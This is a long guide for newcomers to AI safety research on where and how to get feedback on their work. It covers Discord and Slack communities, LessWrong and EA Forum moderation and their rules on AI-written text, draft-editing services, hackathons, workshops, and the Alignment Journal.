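AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, rated the mechanistic interpretability Discord server "very active" in May 2026. But in *Mechanistic interpretability discord events and research*, a funding request on Manifund, the server's organisers write that it has over 3,000 members and has never been very active for its size. They had a reason to emphasise the low activity, since they were asking for money to increase it, but they also know the server better than the directory's editors do. Both descriptions may be accurate if activity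 rises around events. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Website* describes weekly reading-group discussions that have led to joint projects, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* ran through an interpretability server, apparently this one, over a weekend in June 2026. A learner will probably get more attention around an event than in an ordinary week.

The directory marks some communities as invite-only. None of these carries that mark:

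| Community | Rating in May 2026 | What people discuss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | Very active | Everything from general topics to specific fields and local groups |
| EleutherAI (Discord) | Very active | Open AI research, including interpretability and alignment |
| Mech Interp Discord | Very active (its organisers disagree) | Interpretability projects and papers |
| Rob Miles AI Safety (Discord) | Very active | AI safety in general, and Miles's videos |
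| Alignment Jams (Discord) | Very active | Hackathons run by Apart Research |
| Aether (Discord) | Active | Monitoring AI agents through their written reasoning |
| SLT & AI Safety (Discord) | Active | How a model's internal structure changes abruptly in training |

BlueDot Impact's Slack is invitation-only, for people who take or teach its courses. It is unclear whether the Open Source Mech Interp Slack is still active. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* listed it as a place to find collaborators in the winter of 2023–24. The 2024 instructions for TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, invited users to share their projects there, according to a copy on ecosyste.ms. Anyone thinking of joining can check the dates of its latest messages.

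### How long a request lasts

A new message in a Discord or Slack channel appears at the bottom, where people who happen to be online see it, and later messages push it up. By the next morning, most people opening the channel will skip to the newest conversation, and nobody is responsible for going back to unanswered questions.

Nobody appears to have published reply rates for an alignment server. The closest measurements come from *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a study of eight programming communities. In a sample of 749 conversations that the researchers separated by hand, 24% of the opening questions got no answer. In about 173,000 conversations analysed by software, 80% of first replies arrived within 343 seconds.

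Both figures probably make chat communities look more responsive than they are. Shi and colleagues built their sample by picking random messages and tracing the conversation around each one, so a ten-message conversation was ten times as likely to be included as a single unanswered question. The longest wait in the software analysis was 21 minutes, so the software may have missed replies that came hours later. Programmers also ask questions that have definite answers, in rooms with thousands of participants. An alignment server with a couple of hundred active members is likely to be slower.

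A learner can better estimate their chance of getting a useful answer by finding the last twenty questions like their own in the channel. If twelve got a useful answer, the rate is about 60%, though with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The search takes 15 minutes and also shows who answers.

Timing may matter too. Shi and colleagues found that 30% of the unanswered questions were posted during a busy conversation about something else. They don't compare this with the share among answered questions, so bad timing may not have been the cause, but waiting for a lull does no harm. The programmers they studied were most active on weekdays, around 9–10, 13–14 and 18–21 UTC, and quietest from 1 to 6 UTC. If nobody has replied after a day, the learner can reasonably post once more with something added, such as the result of another run.

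### Rewriting a request

Suppose the learner with the honesty experiment posts a link to a fourteen-page document with the message "Hi everyone, I'm developing an agenda for making language models honest by steering their internal states. Thoughts?"

If a learner asks a Discord or Slack community for feedback on their work, answering would take an hour of reading, and only a few members know enough to answer well. Those members can't tell from the message whether the work is worth the hour, and even a short reply might start a long argument. It is easiest for each of them to leave it to somebody else.

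The same learner could ask this instead:

> I add a "truthful minus untruthful" direction to the activations at layer 14 of a 3B open model. On 200 open-ended questions, the share of answers with no false statement rises from 61% to 74%. A random direction of the same size gives 62%. But the steered answers are about 40% shorter (plot below). If I keep only the 70 questions where both answers have similar length, the gain falls to 4 points. Is that a fair comparison, or should I cap the length and generate everything again? The 30-line script is linked here.

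A stranger can answer this in two minutes. They might point out that the 70 remaining questions are an unusual subset, because steering changed which answers were short, and that 4 points on 70 questions is about three answers, too few to conclude anything from. Capping the length is the better test, on more questions if possible.

The rewritten message gives the model, the numbers, the control the learner has already run and the choice they face. The plot and the script are also hard to fake, so they show the learner has done some work. Shi and colleagues recommend including example code because without it, helpers first have to ask what is going on. They base this on reading conversations and didn't test whether including code makes a reply more likely.

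A narrow question can also be a good way to get feedback on a broad research agenda. A learner can look for the claim that would undermine the proposal if it were false, and ask about that. For example, if a fourteen-page proposal rests mainly on a measured gain, the learner can ask whether the gain disappears after controlling for length.

Chat questions take little time to prepare. The three-page plan in the earlier example saved 2.5 hours for each hour spent on it. If a chat question takes 20 minutes to prepare and a useful answer saves two hours, asking questions would match that rate if about 42% of them got useful answers.

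### From answers to shared work

A single answer on Discord or Slack rarely amounts to a review, but someone who has answered several questions about an experiment already knows the set-up and can read a draft with much less effort than a stranger. Learners can make people more likely to keep answering by reporting the results of any checks they suggest and by answering other people's questions.

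At least one case of a Discord server reviewing a draft is well documented. Early drafts of *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), which studies whether researchers can predict which training texts a model will memorise, were shared with EleutherAI's interpretability reading group and its whole Discord server. The acknowledgements thank three people, including one under the pseudonym Gurkenglas, for identifying errors in the results and questioning assumptions, and two others for copy-editing. The researchers worked with EleutherAI, though, so the case shows how a server's members help people they already know.

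Becoming known usually means joining someone else's project. Phang and colleagues write that at EleutherAI, one person starts a project by running a first experiment alone, then recruits volunteers and asks for shared computing power. The project may get its own public channel, where other members can read updates and help with problems. Phang and colleagues report, anecdotally and without numbers, that people with little computer science and no research background have become core contributors or even project leads within weeks. They also say that volunteers often lose interest, deliver late or never deliver. A newcomer who finishes one small task on time therefore stands out quickly.

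EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (SOAR) is a five-week programme on its Discord server. It is open to anyone, including self-taught people with no research experience. The 2026 projects involved 6 to 30 hours of work a week, and contributors get credit on work that may lead to a publication. One team studied inoculation prompts, which developers use during training to limit the unwanted behaviour a model learns from it, and produced a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2026. Applications are closed until next year.

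The first SOAR, in August 2025, grew out of a conversation in the server's off-topic channel. According to EleutherAI, over 500 people applied and 142 got in, a far higher share than at the fellowships that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Two of the 12 projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants were still active at the end. At least four papers reached conference workshops, and most of the participants involved had not published before. Only one of the four, on reducing false statements by language models, is close to alignment. The others are about piano music, audio compression and how models see space.

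One participant went on to MATS and believes that SOAR made him look like an aspiring machine-learning researcher instead of a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". EleutherAI chose to publish his account, so it is weak evidence about the typical participant. Still, it is consistent with hiring managers telling Teichman that they rely on people who have worked with a candidate. A mentor who watched someone work for five weeks can write that kind of reference, unlike someone who answered two questions in a channel.

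### Unknown answerers and lost answers

The person who answers a question on Discord or Slack may be an expert or someone who first read about the topic last week, and a username doesn't show which. AISafety.info's *What should I do with my machine learning research idea* tells learners to use their best judgement about which feedback is accurate, which is hard for someone who asked because they lacked that judgement. Asking for a check the learner can run is safer than asking for an opinion, as it is with feedback from an AI model.

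Good answers also get lost. EleutherAI's Discord is searchable, but a workspace on Slack's free plan shows only the last 90 days of history, and Slack may delete anything over a year old, according to its *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*. Learners should copy each useful answer into their notes, along with the date, the result of checking it, and the name of the person who gave it, which they will also need for the acknowledgements.

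### Conceptual work and AI-written theories

Conceptual work is the hardest to get reviewed in chat because it has no plot to look at and often needs pages of definitions. Chatbots have made this harder by helping people produce grand theories in an afternoon. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* (2025) reports that moderators of one Reddit community had been banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or created a god. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* shows that the forum, which carries much of the field's writing, rejects many theories as AI-written.

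John David Pressman, who often posts about the psychology of language models, writes in *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy* (2025) that he gets so many messages from people caught up in chatbot conversations that he has more or less learned to tune them out. Readers on alignment chat servers face the same kind of message, and a sincere newcomer with a new framework for alignment can easily be ignored along with the rest. It helps to write in one's own words, name the closest earlier work, and ask about one step of the argument.

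Chat communities do give ideas some attention. EleutherAI published a series of blog posts on alignment that came largely out of discussions on its server, according to Phang and colleagues. AISafety.info suggests taking a new idea to the AI Alignment Slack after checking that nobody has already discussed it. It also suggests finding someone working on a similar topic to swap feedback with. A swap is probably better for a long argument, because the other person has agreed to read it.

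### Results that could be misused

Anyone can read a public server, including competitors and people who want to cause harm. Phang and colleagues say that outsiders have ample opportunity to publish ideas from EleutherAI's channels without credit, and they accept this as a consequence of working in the open. Competitors are the lesser worry for most learners, because a newcomer's three-week experiment is more likely to go unnoticed than to be stolen.

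The risk of misuse is a better reason to keep work private. Before posting, a learner can ask what a hostile reader could do with the message that they couldn't do already. For most work on small models and published methods, the answer is not much. The answer is different for a prompt that reliably gets a widely used model to help with weapons, or a cheap new method for removing the safeguards from a downloadable one. Nobody else will make this decision in time. EleutherAI considers its major releases carefully, but Phang and colleagues say it cannot apply the same scrutiny to every discussion and relies on community norms.

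A learner who finds a flaw in a company's model should first report it to the company through its address for security reports. Otherwise, the learner can message one researcher whose published work covers the problem, describe the kind of result without the working details, and ask how to proceed. They can also ask in a channel: "I have a result on removing safeguards that I'd rather not post. Who handles these?" If someone they don't know offers to help privately, that alone is not a good reason to send the details.

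Often only part of the result is dangerous. A learner who wants to know whether an 80% success rate is statistically sound can post the graph, the number of trials and the scoring method, and leave out the prompts. A beginner who instead treats every idea as hazardous and keeps it secret will get no feedback. When in doubt, it makes sense to start with one trusted reader, because the learner can post the rest later, but deleting a public message doesn't remove copies of it.

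## Forum posts and comment threads

A forum post and its comments remain easy to find, unlike messages in a busy chat channel, so a researcher can still reply a year later. However, newcomers must first get past moderators, and readers then publicly score their work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about how to reason well. The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for established researchers. AI safety is also one of the main subjects on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

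### A first post on LessWrong

When new users start a post on LessWrong, they see a notice in which the moderators compare a first post to a university application. The moderators ask for a clear introduction, answers to existing counterarguments and careful reasoning about probabilities, and warn that they hold writing about AI to a particularly high standard. One commenter objected that such a notice would make them revise for too long or discard good ideas. A moderator shared the worry, because the people who take the warning seriously may be the ones whose posts were already fine.

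A moderator checks the submission before it goes live. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, moderators who reject a post usually tick boxes that send the author stock explanations, and often add a more specific message. The stock reasons include introductory-level AI content, muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and failure to address earlier discussion.

An archived page of LessWrong's public moderation log, apparently from late 2024, gives ten reasons for rejecting posts. Three are low-quality or introductory AI content, three are an unclear introduction, and the other four appear once each. Five of the ten concern how quickly a moderator could see the point: the three unclear introductions, an overlong abstract, and a post whose novelty the moderator couldn't judge offhand. The overlong abstract was for a paper on sycophancy, or agreement bias, which is clearly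 an alignment topic.

These reasons do not always identify what is wrong with a post. Of the posts said to need a clearer introduction, one presented an alternative to the wheel and another described a "divine interconnectedness". A clearer introduction would probably not have fixed either post.

Rejected posts go on a public page so anyone can check the moderators' decisions. The page leaves out the author's username, so a rejection does little harm to a newcomer's reputation. An author who disagrees can message the team or raise the decision in the monthly Open Thread, a page for introductions and small questions.

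LessWrong publishes individual moderation decisions but no regular statistics, so these figures come from remarks by moderators and users. In 2023, moderators were rejecting a few posts and about nine comments a day, while two or three comments a day from newish users met the bar, or roughly one in five. By early 2026, according to one moderator, the site was receiving about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or 25 to 75 seconds per post. A critic of the site's policy counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026, about 18 a day, including those by established users.

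A newcomer can't fairly compare a rejection today with someone else's acceptance a few years ago. In *LW moderation* (2023), a moderator explains that the team used to approve most earnest and readable contributions, even ones it thought were bad. The moderator had come to think the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving.

After approval, moderators watch the user's next few submissions, and LessWrong automatically limits how much new users can write. As of January 2025, someone with less than 5 karma, the running total of votes on their writing, could publish three comments a day and two posts a week. Replies under the user's own post count towards the comment limit, so a newcomer who gets five good questions on the first day can't answer each one separately and would do better to answer several people in one comment.

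At −1 karma or below, the limits tighten to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. A single downvoter can cause this. The moderator who designed the system admits that it will sometimes be unfair to people posting in good faith and compares this to getting caught in a spam filter.

### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum share a database, according to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote any LessWrong post or comment to their site. Promotion is therefore a sign that at least one established researcher or moderator thought the work relevant and good.

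Non-members can also submit posts and comments directly to the AI Alignment Forum, which puts them in a queue, promises a decision within three days, and gives at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. Meanwhile, the submission appears on LessWrong, presumably after the usual check if it is the user's first. A one-sentence explanation is limited feedback, but few other channels promise as much by a fixed date.

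*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* shows how an outsider can get a substantive correction. Its author, who had published safety research but was not a member, argued that the forum was closed to the public and that nobody was processing applications, and asked why. A moderator replied that nearly all the researchers the team had consulted when setting up the site did not want to join an open forum, because they expected low-quality discussion. The moderator added that members act more like curators than authors, and that the team never answered the "application". The author called this a huge shift in their understanding.

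The author then asked whether their own track record was good enough, adding that they didn't mind what the answer was. The moderator said that it wasn't, and that the author would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references, but admitted that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, the author's area. The thread was about the forum's rules and the author was not a beginner, so it is weak evidence of how often an unknown learner's experiment gets this much attention.

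The moderator also advised people to message the team and ask for a decision if their LessWrong posts had not been promoted after a day. At the time, one or two people a month did so, and the moderator could have handled ten times as many.

### The EA Forum

Publishing on the EA Forum is easier. Users don't need karma to post, comment or vote, according to the forum's manual. A moderator checks a newcomer's first contribution, but the forum describes this as a measure against spam and invites anyone who has waited more than 24 hours to get in touch. The forum later adopted LessWrong's automatic limits, partly because more new users were posting low-quality AI-generated text.

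Passing a forum's spam check gives authors a place to post after a rejection elsewhere, but they learn almost nothing about their work from it, and readers may not respond. *Issue with AI alignment* is an EA Forum post by a newcomer who had earlier posted an idea on LessWrong to get feedback, but the moderators rejected it. The newcomer wrote that they would welcome hearing that they were a "nut job" if someone explained why in terms they could understand. A list of links on LessWrong shows the EA Forum post with a score of one point, probably from the author's own automatic upvote.

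### Rules on AI-written text

LessWrong's 2025 policy asked writers to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators now say the policy amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

Under LessWrong's 2026 update, text counts as AI output if a model wrote it, if a model substantially edited a person's draft, or if a person edited a model's draft. Authors have to put such text in a labelled block or collapsible section. Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited can stay outside, and so can facts and arguments that a model helped to find, as long as the author puts them in their own words. Oliver Habryka, a site administrator, says editing becomes substantial somewhere between changing occasional sentences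 and rewriting several in a row.

Software scores the unlabelled text and rejects posts that score above a threshold. In 2026 the moderators lowered the threshold and extended the check to established users. Labelling everything does little to help newcomers, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of AI blocks.

The EA Forum (2026) labels AI-written posts instead of rejecting them. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but conscientious people added disclosures they didn't need, while others published barely edited AI text and claimed to have revised it substantially. Since 3 July 2026, the forum has used Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that posts with a little AI text may get no label. Authors can dispute a label by email.

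| Use of AI | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Allowed if the edits are light | Recommended |
| Finding facts, with the author writing them up | Allowed | Recommended if the author checks them |
| Rewriting whole paragraphs | Labelled block | Allowed, with an automatic label if Pangram detects enough |
| Writing a post from bullet points | Labelled block, and unlikely to pass as a first post | Discouraged; moderators move bad examples off the front page |

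An author can see the EA Forum's label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. A comment by a LessWrong moderator suggests that LessWrong also uses Pangram, so a newcomer worried about automatic rejection there could try this check first, though the two sites may set different thresholds.

### Arguments over AI-written posts

LessWrong's moderators argue that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers use it to learn what the author believes and how firmly, and expect the author to be able to explain why. If a model wrote "I was surprised by this result", perhaps nobody was surprised. A second moderator cares more about readers' attention, and argues that authors vouch that every sentence they publish is worth reading, but may never have considered whether it is if a model wrote it.

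Some readers also complain about the volume of posts. One daily reader of the EA Forum described 15 to 20 new posts on a typical day, many of them AI-generated and by new users. This reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, and asked for stricter rules because the AI posts were crowding newcomers out.

On the other side, a writer who works over 60 hours a week said they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not writing it up at all. One commenter on the EA Forum's policy argued that it targets the wrong thing, because someone can repeat a model's mistaken reasoning in their own words and get no label, while someone who checks every claim and revises the text many times still gets one. Neel Nanda objected that LessWrong's rule, as he read it, would require him to label several of his popular posts, which he dictates and then edits with a model's help. He expected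 readers to take the label as a sign that the text was worthless. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, and their detector gave all four of his examples a score of zero.

The critics are right that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who typed it, but readers have to decide what to open before they can judge that. A long, well-organised post used to show that someone had put in some effort, and now it may have taken a minute to produce. Readers who ignore AI-written posts by strangers will miss some good ideas, but reading all of them would take hours a day.

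Writers also seem to misjudge how much a model has changed their work. Habryka has been surprised by how badly people, including experienced users, judge whether they would stand behind AI-edited text as if they had written it. One writer who objected to the 2026 rule was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictating them and having Claude, Anthropic's model, clean up the transcripts. They had noticed no loss of quality, but when they reread the cleaned-up transcripts, they found them basically useless and began rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation. Habryka suggests that people who do stand behind a heavily edited post ask the moderators for an exemption before publishing.

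Another reason for learners to write their own posts is to find out where their understanding is wrong. If a model wrote the reasoning, a commenter may correct a mistake the learner never made, while the learner's misunderstanding stays hidden.

### Rejections, scores and silence

A stock rejection is fair evidence that a post's first two paragraphs didn't show its value, but weak evidence about the experiment. The author can test those paragraphs by showing them to a friend and asking what the main claim is. If the friend gets it right, the stock reason may still apply to another problem, such as a missing link to earlier work, which the author can search for.

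A rejection for suspected AI text is different, because software may have made the decision. The critic who counted LessWrong's accepted posts also searched its log and found that moderators had made about 12 such rejections by hand in six months. Most of the others were automatic. This kind of rejection is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of the idea. However, LessWrong's moderators also warn about agreement bias, and say that people who developed a rejected idea in long conversations with a model will most likely not get approval on that topic and should try much narrower ones. This advice deserves more weight than the rejection itself, because the moderators see a lot of these posts.

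Scores depend on who votes as well as how many people do. LessWrong gives more voting power to users whose writing has received more upvotes, and anyone can cast a strong vote. One commenter complained that a strong vote can count for six or more ordinary ones. A score of 12 might therefore come from a dozen people who mildly liked a post, or from two who liked it a lot.

LessWrong's moderators think a low score usually reflects a real weakness. They find that downvoted work by new users tends to be poorly argued, hard to read, rude, or a repeat of an old discussion, and that well-argued disagreement with the forum's usual views does well. These are the impressions of people defending their own system, but they have read far more of these posts than anyone else. Technical work is the main exception. One user complained of losing karma for factually correct claims that voters didn't know enough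 to assess, and a moderator agreed that this was a hard problem. Two downvotes without a comment are therefore weak evidence that an experiment's method is flawed.

A high score on a post without comments mostly shows that readers want more posts like it. Readers can upvote without opening the code. The moderators acknowledge that even low-quality contributions tend to get some upvotes if they agree with the forum's consensus, and many if they are funny or moving. If a newcomer's graph supports a popular view, a score of 40 points is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the controls.

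On LessWrong, votes on comments are more informative than votes on posts, because readers can vote separately on whether they want to see more of a comment and whether they agree with it. A post gets only one score, which mixes these judgements. If a comment has a high score but many disagreement votes, that suggests its claim was interesting but probably wrong, or at least unpopular. Someone with a narrow claim can therefore learn more by making it in a comment under a relevant post.

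Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret. Most comments on LessWrong get no votes, and neither forum appears to publish how many replies newcomers' posts get. Suppose that 30 out of 100 first posts contain a sound result, and that 30% of those get a substantive comment, compared with 15% of the rest. A post that gets no substantive comment then has a 26% chance of being sound, down from 30%. These figures are invented, but silence will remain weak evidence that a post is unsound as long as most good posts also go unanswered.

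Timing and reputation affect all these outcomes. The EA Forum ranks newer posts and posts with more karma higher on its front page, so a post that gets no early votes moves down the page before most people see it. Established authors can start slowly because readers already expect something worthwhile. LessWrong's guide advises newcomers to state their point at once but says that people with a reputation can get away with a more literary opening.

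### Posts that experts can answer

Nobody seems to have tested which features of a post attract comments from experts. The reasons LessWrong's moderators give for rejecting posts are indirect evidence, since an expert skimming the front page has no more time than a moderator does. The moderators advise rejected authors to try again with a short post that makes their strongest argument, and point out that academic writing has different norms.

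The learner with the honesty experiment could begin like this:

> I added a "truthful minus untruthful" direction to a 3B model's activations, and the share of its answers with no false statement rose by 13 points. Most of the gain seems to come from shorter answers. When I capped answer length, the gain fell to 5 points (63% to 68% on 600 questions, so the true effect could be zero). I used the method from the post linked here, which did not control for length. Is there a better way to control for length than a cap?

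An expert can tell from the first two sentences whether they know anything about the problem. The numbers let readers dispute the result, and the writer's admission that the effect could be zero encourages them to do so. As in a chat channel, the narrow question takes little effort to answer.

Linking to the original post shows moderators that the learner knows the earlier work. LessWrong also displays a link to the new post underneath the original, where its author and readers, the people most likely to have an opinion, may come across the new result.

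A learner who isn't ready to write a full post can ask in an open thread, where standards are much lower. After rejecting one newcomer's question as a post, LessWrong's moderators pointed them to a thread for questions about AI. In *Open Thread* (2023), someone suspected that their alignment method was so simple that others had already tried it. They asked about previous work, potential pitfalls and places to submit it. The question about previous work is sensible because anyone who knows of some can reply with a link. Asking for "potential pitfalls" is as hard to answer as "Thoughts?" in a chat channel, and a question about the step they trusted least would have been easier.

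## Review schemes, hackathons and workshop submissions

A forum post gets expert comments only if an expert opens it and chooses to reply. Forum draft editors, hackathon judges, and workshop and journal reviewers have already agreed to read strangers' work. Learners still have to qualify for their feedback, usually by meeting a deadline, fitting a topic or having enough karma.

### Free help with drafts

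LessWrong has offered free feedback on drafts since about 2021. Anyone with at least 100 karma can press a button while editing a post to open a chat with Justis, a professional editor whom LessWrong pays. Justis wrote in *PSA* (2025) that he aims to respond within about a day. He comments on the draft and sends a longer assessment in the chat, on anything from typos to whether the argument makes sense. There is no fixed limit on requests, and the team had asked a user to slow down only once in four years. Authors could also ask about an idea they hadn't drafted yet or a Google Doc, according to *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*.

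Justis does the same work on the EA Forum for users with 200 karma. Neither forum appears to publish how many drafts he has read, but he writes that many people click the button on LessWrong and that people click it only occasionally on the EA Forum.

Nearly every request from an eligible author gets an answer, the wait is about a day, and asking takes a few minutes. Few other human readers are that easy to reach. But Justis is a generalist, although he says he can follow and usefully engage with most technical drafts. He might well notice that the write-up of the honesty experiment claims more than its numbers support, but he is less likely to know whether somebody has already shown that shorter answers explain the effect. LessWrong originally offered to find experts for authors who wanted them, but the 2025 description mentions only Justis.

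*Editing Advice for LessWrong Users*, written by an editor who handles feedback requests, reports that many of them are for proofreading and clearer wording. This help is especially useful to newcomers, since an unclear introduction is a common reason for rejecting a first post. Most people writing a first post don't have the 100 karma required to request feedback, but they can earn it by commenting or message the team to ask for an exception.

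It is unclear whether LessWrong's feedback service still runs in December 2026. Anyone with enough karma can check by opening a new draft and looking for the feedback button. LessWrong replaced its post editor this year with one that lets an AI model comment on drafts, and authors can still reach the moderators by chat before publishing.

A service run by one person can stop without much warning. A moderator at the Centre for Effective Altruism ran an earlier one for the EA Forum. In a December 2021 update to *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*, Aaron announced that he had left the organisation and no longer read drafts. He said the service was in wide demand and invited volunteers to take over.

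### AI Safety Support's feedback events

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people get into the field, tried to provide the expertise that an editor lacks. In its published plan, *Enabling more feedback*, Lorenz argues that independent researchers miss out on the casual comments that colleagues make over lunch. She writes that emails and video calls are a poor substitute because one person explains the context, the other gives feedback, and the conversation rarely goes deeper.

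The organisation therefore proposed live events of about 90 minutes, in which a researcher would briefly present some work and everyone would then discuss it freely. People could leave at any time, and a break after 45 minutes would make leaving easier for anyone too embarrassed to walk out during the discussion. There were separate forms for applying to present and for joining the participants' mailing list. The organisers particularly wanted participants who already knew AI safety research, and hoped that the same people would keep coming and get to know one another.

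Those participants were hard to get. Lorenz reports on one event, which went well. The presenters found it encouraging, and one participant said they were "hungry for discussions" because they had so little contact with AI safety people. Another said they couldn't come regularly because the event took too long. Eight researchers who attend for 90 minutes together spend twelve hours on one project, as much time as a mentor might spend on a fellow in three months.

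The organisation shut down in July 2023, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. In the comments under *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, its organiser, JJ, attributes the closure to burnout and a lack of money. The money ran out while JJ was waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. A donor who could have paid for another year had hesitated, assuming that the fund's managers had concerns about the project. A few days after announcing the closure, JJ learned that the fund was simply short of money. The feedback events had shown some promise, and nothing in JJ's account suggests that they failed for lack of learners.

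### Research hackathons

Hackathons can run despite the shortage of volunteers because each judge gives only a few hours, once. Apart Research, a non-profit that supports new AI safety researchers, runs them over weekends, online and at local sites. Teams produce a small piece of research on a set theme and submit a short report, with any code and data. At one event, described in Apart Research's *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, teams had 55 and a half hours, from 8:30 on Friday evening to 4:00 on Monday morning, Central European Time. The judges then had until Wednesday afternoon to review the submissions.

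The judging criteria for an April 2026 hackathon on AI and biology were novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation, according to *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026). The organisers expected more than 100 teams and had over 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations. If three judges read each of 100 entries, each judge would read seven or eight, which would take about two and a half hours at 20 minutes per entry.

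Judges differ in how harshly they score, so an entry scored by two lenient judges could beat a better one scored by two strict judges. Apart Research's *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* describes an earlier event on start-ups, with four-page reports as entries, where a statistical model corrected for this before the organisers chose the winners.

Written comments can be very short. One reviewer left a single public sentence on Giftson T's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), an entry about a proposed treaty, calling the analysis thoughtful and listing two of the problems the entry raises. The entrant learns that somebody understood the report, but not what to fix. In Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*, a judge praises one project for "great execution and very clear writeup" and for its careful documentation. That is more specific,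 but it is about a leading entry, and the judges' comments on weaker entries would be more useful to most learners.

Hackathon comments are thin, which makes sense because Apart Research says it uses hackathons to filter for talent. It then supports the people it picks through two longer programmes, the Studio and the Fellowship, though it says it is at capacity and cannot support all the qualified applicants without more money. According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, invited teams have about two weeks to turn their entry into a polished blog post. The post is also their application to the Studio, and they get fuller comments on it than on their hackathon entry.

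Fewer people compete for those invitations than the number of sign-ups suggests. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that a January 2026 hackathon on manipulation by AI systems drew more than 500 participants but only 70 projects. The start-up event had 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries. If teams averaged four people, roughly half the people who signed up for each event never submitted anything. The January prizes totalled only $2,000, but Apart Research's *AI Manipulation Hackathon* also offered the top teams a chance to present at a workshop in Paris the next month.

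A learner can't normally use a hackathon to get an opinion on three weeks of existing work, because the organisers set the theme and the time limit. A hackathon suits someone who has trouble finishing things, or who wants to know how they compare with other newcomers. Apart publishes the entries, so a learner can read ten of them and rank their own among them. Comparing that ranking with the judges' choices may teach the learner more than the judges' comment on their entry.

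Apart also checks entries for dangerous information before releasing them. At the biology event, the organisers held back code and data that could make misuse easier, and ruled out some themes. Entrants who worry about making a result public therefore get a second opinion on whether to publish it.

Prize contests once offered more feedback. One organiser of the AI Alignment Prize, which ran in the late 2010s, tried to write comments for every entrant and later said that this had been very valuable for both the entrants and the organiser. Like the editing services, this feedback depended on one organiser's willingness to provide it.

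### Workshop papers

Workshops are small meetings on one subject, usually attached to a large machine-learning conference. They accept shorter and less finished papers than the conference does, which suits a learner with one good experiment. Submission is generally free. Reviewing is usually double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't see each other's names, and reviewers don't know that an author is unaffiliated.

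Most of these meetings handle papers through a site called OpenReview, which can delay unaffiliated authors. According to *Submission instructions* from Algorithmic Learning Theory, a theory conference with an October 2026 deadline, new accounts without an institutional email address can spend up to two weeks in moderation, while accounts with one are activated immediately. Opening an account a month ahead leaves enough time for this. Under the same instructions, papers can be any length, but reviewers may not read beyond page 12.

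There seems to be no published overview of acceptance rates or review lengths at alignment workshops in 2025 and 2026. Newcomers do get in, including the software developer with the 453-hour project and several first-time authors from EleutherAI's summer programme. But people write about their acceptances more often than their rejections, so these cases are weak evidence of a newcomer's chances. Some workshops leave their reviews public on OpenReview, and a learner can find out in half an hour whether last year's reviewers typically wrote a paragraph or a page, and whether they engaged with the methods.

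The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication, complain that workshops filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and don't give authors a formal publication. These complaints are fair, though the founders have an alternative to promote. They matter less to someone who mainly wants comments, because the reviews arrive before anyone has to pay for travel. It is still worth checking whether the workshop expects an author of every accepted paper to register and attend.

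Because a workshop paper isn't formally published, its author can usually fix the problems reviewers found and submit a longer version elsewhere.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers in summer 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Until then, authors could email the editors to ask for an invitation. The journal's eight senior editors usually recruit another researcher to run each paper's review, and people can nominate themselves to review a manuscript that interests them.

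Most experiments by newcomers fall outside its scope. The editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a formal framework or an argument precise enough to be refuted. They reject some kinds of paper without review, including new benchmarks, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would almost certainly reject the honesty experiment, with its gain of a few points on one 3B model, without review. A paper that proved something general about when answer length can be mistaken for honesty could have a better chance. The editors also welcome refutations of published results and say they would like more negative results.

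Papers that pass this filter should get unusually careful reviews, because the journal plans to pay for them. Under one tentative schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, with an extra $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted one week early, would earn $600. The founders think about $3,000 per paper is reasonable to spend on reviewers.

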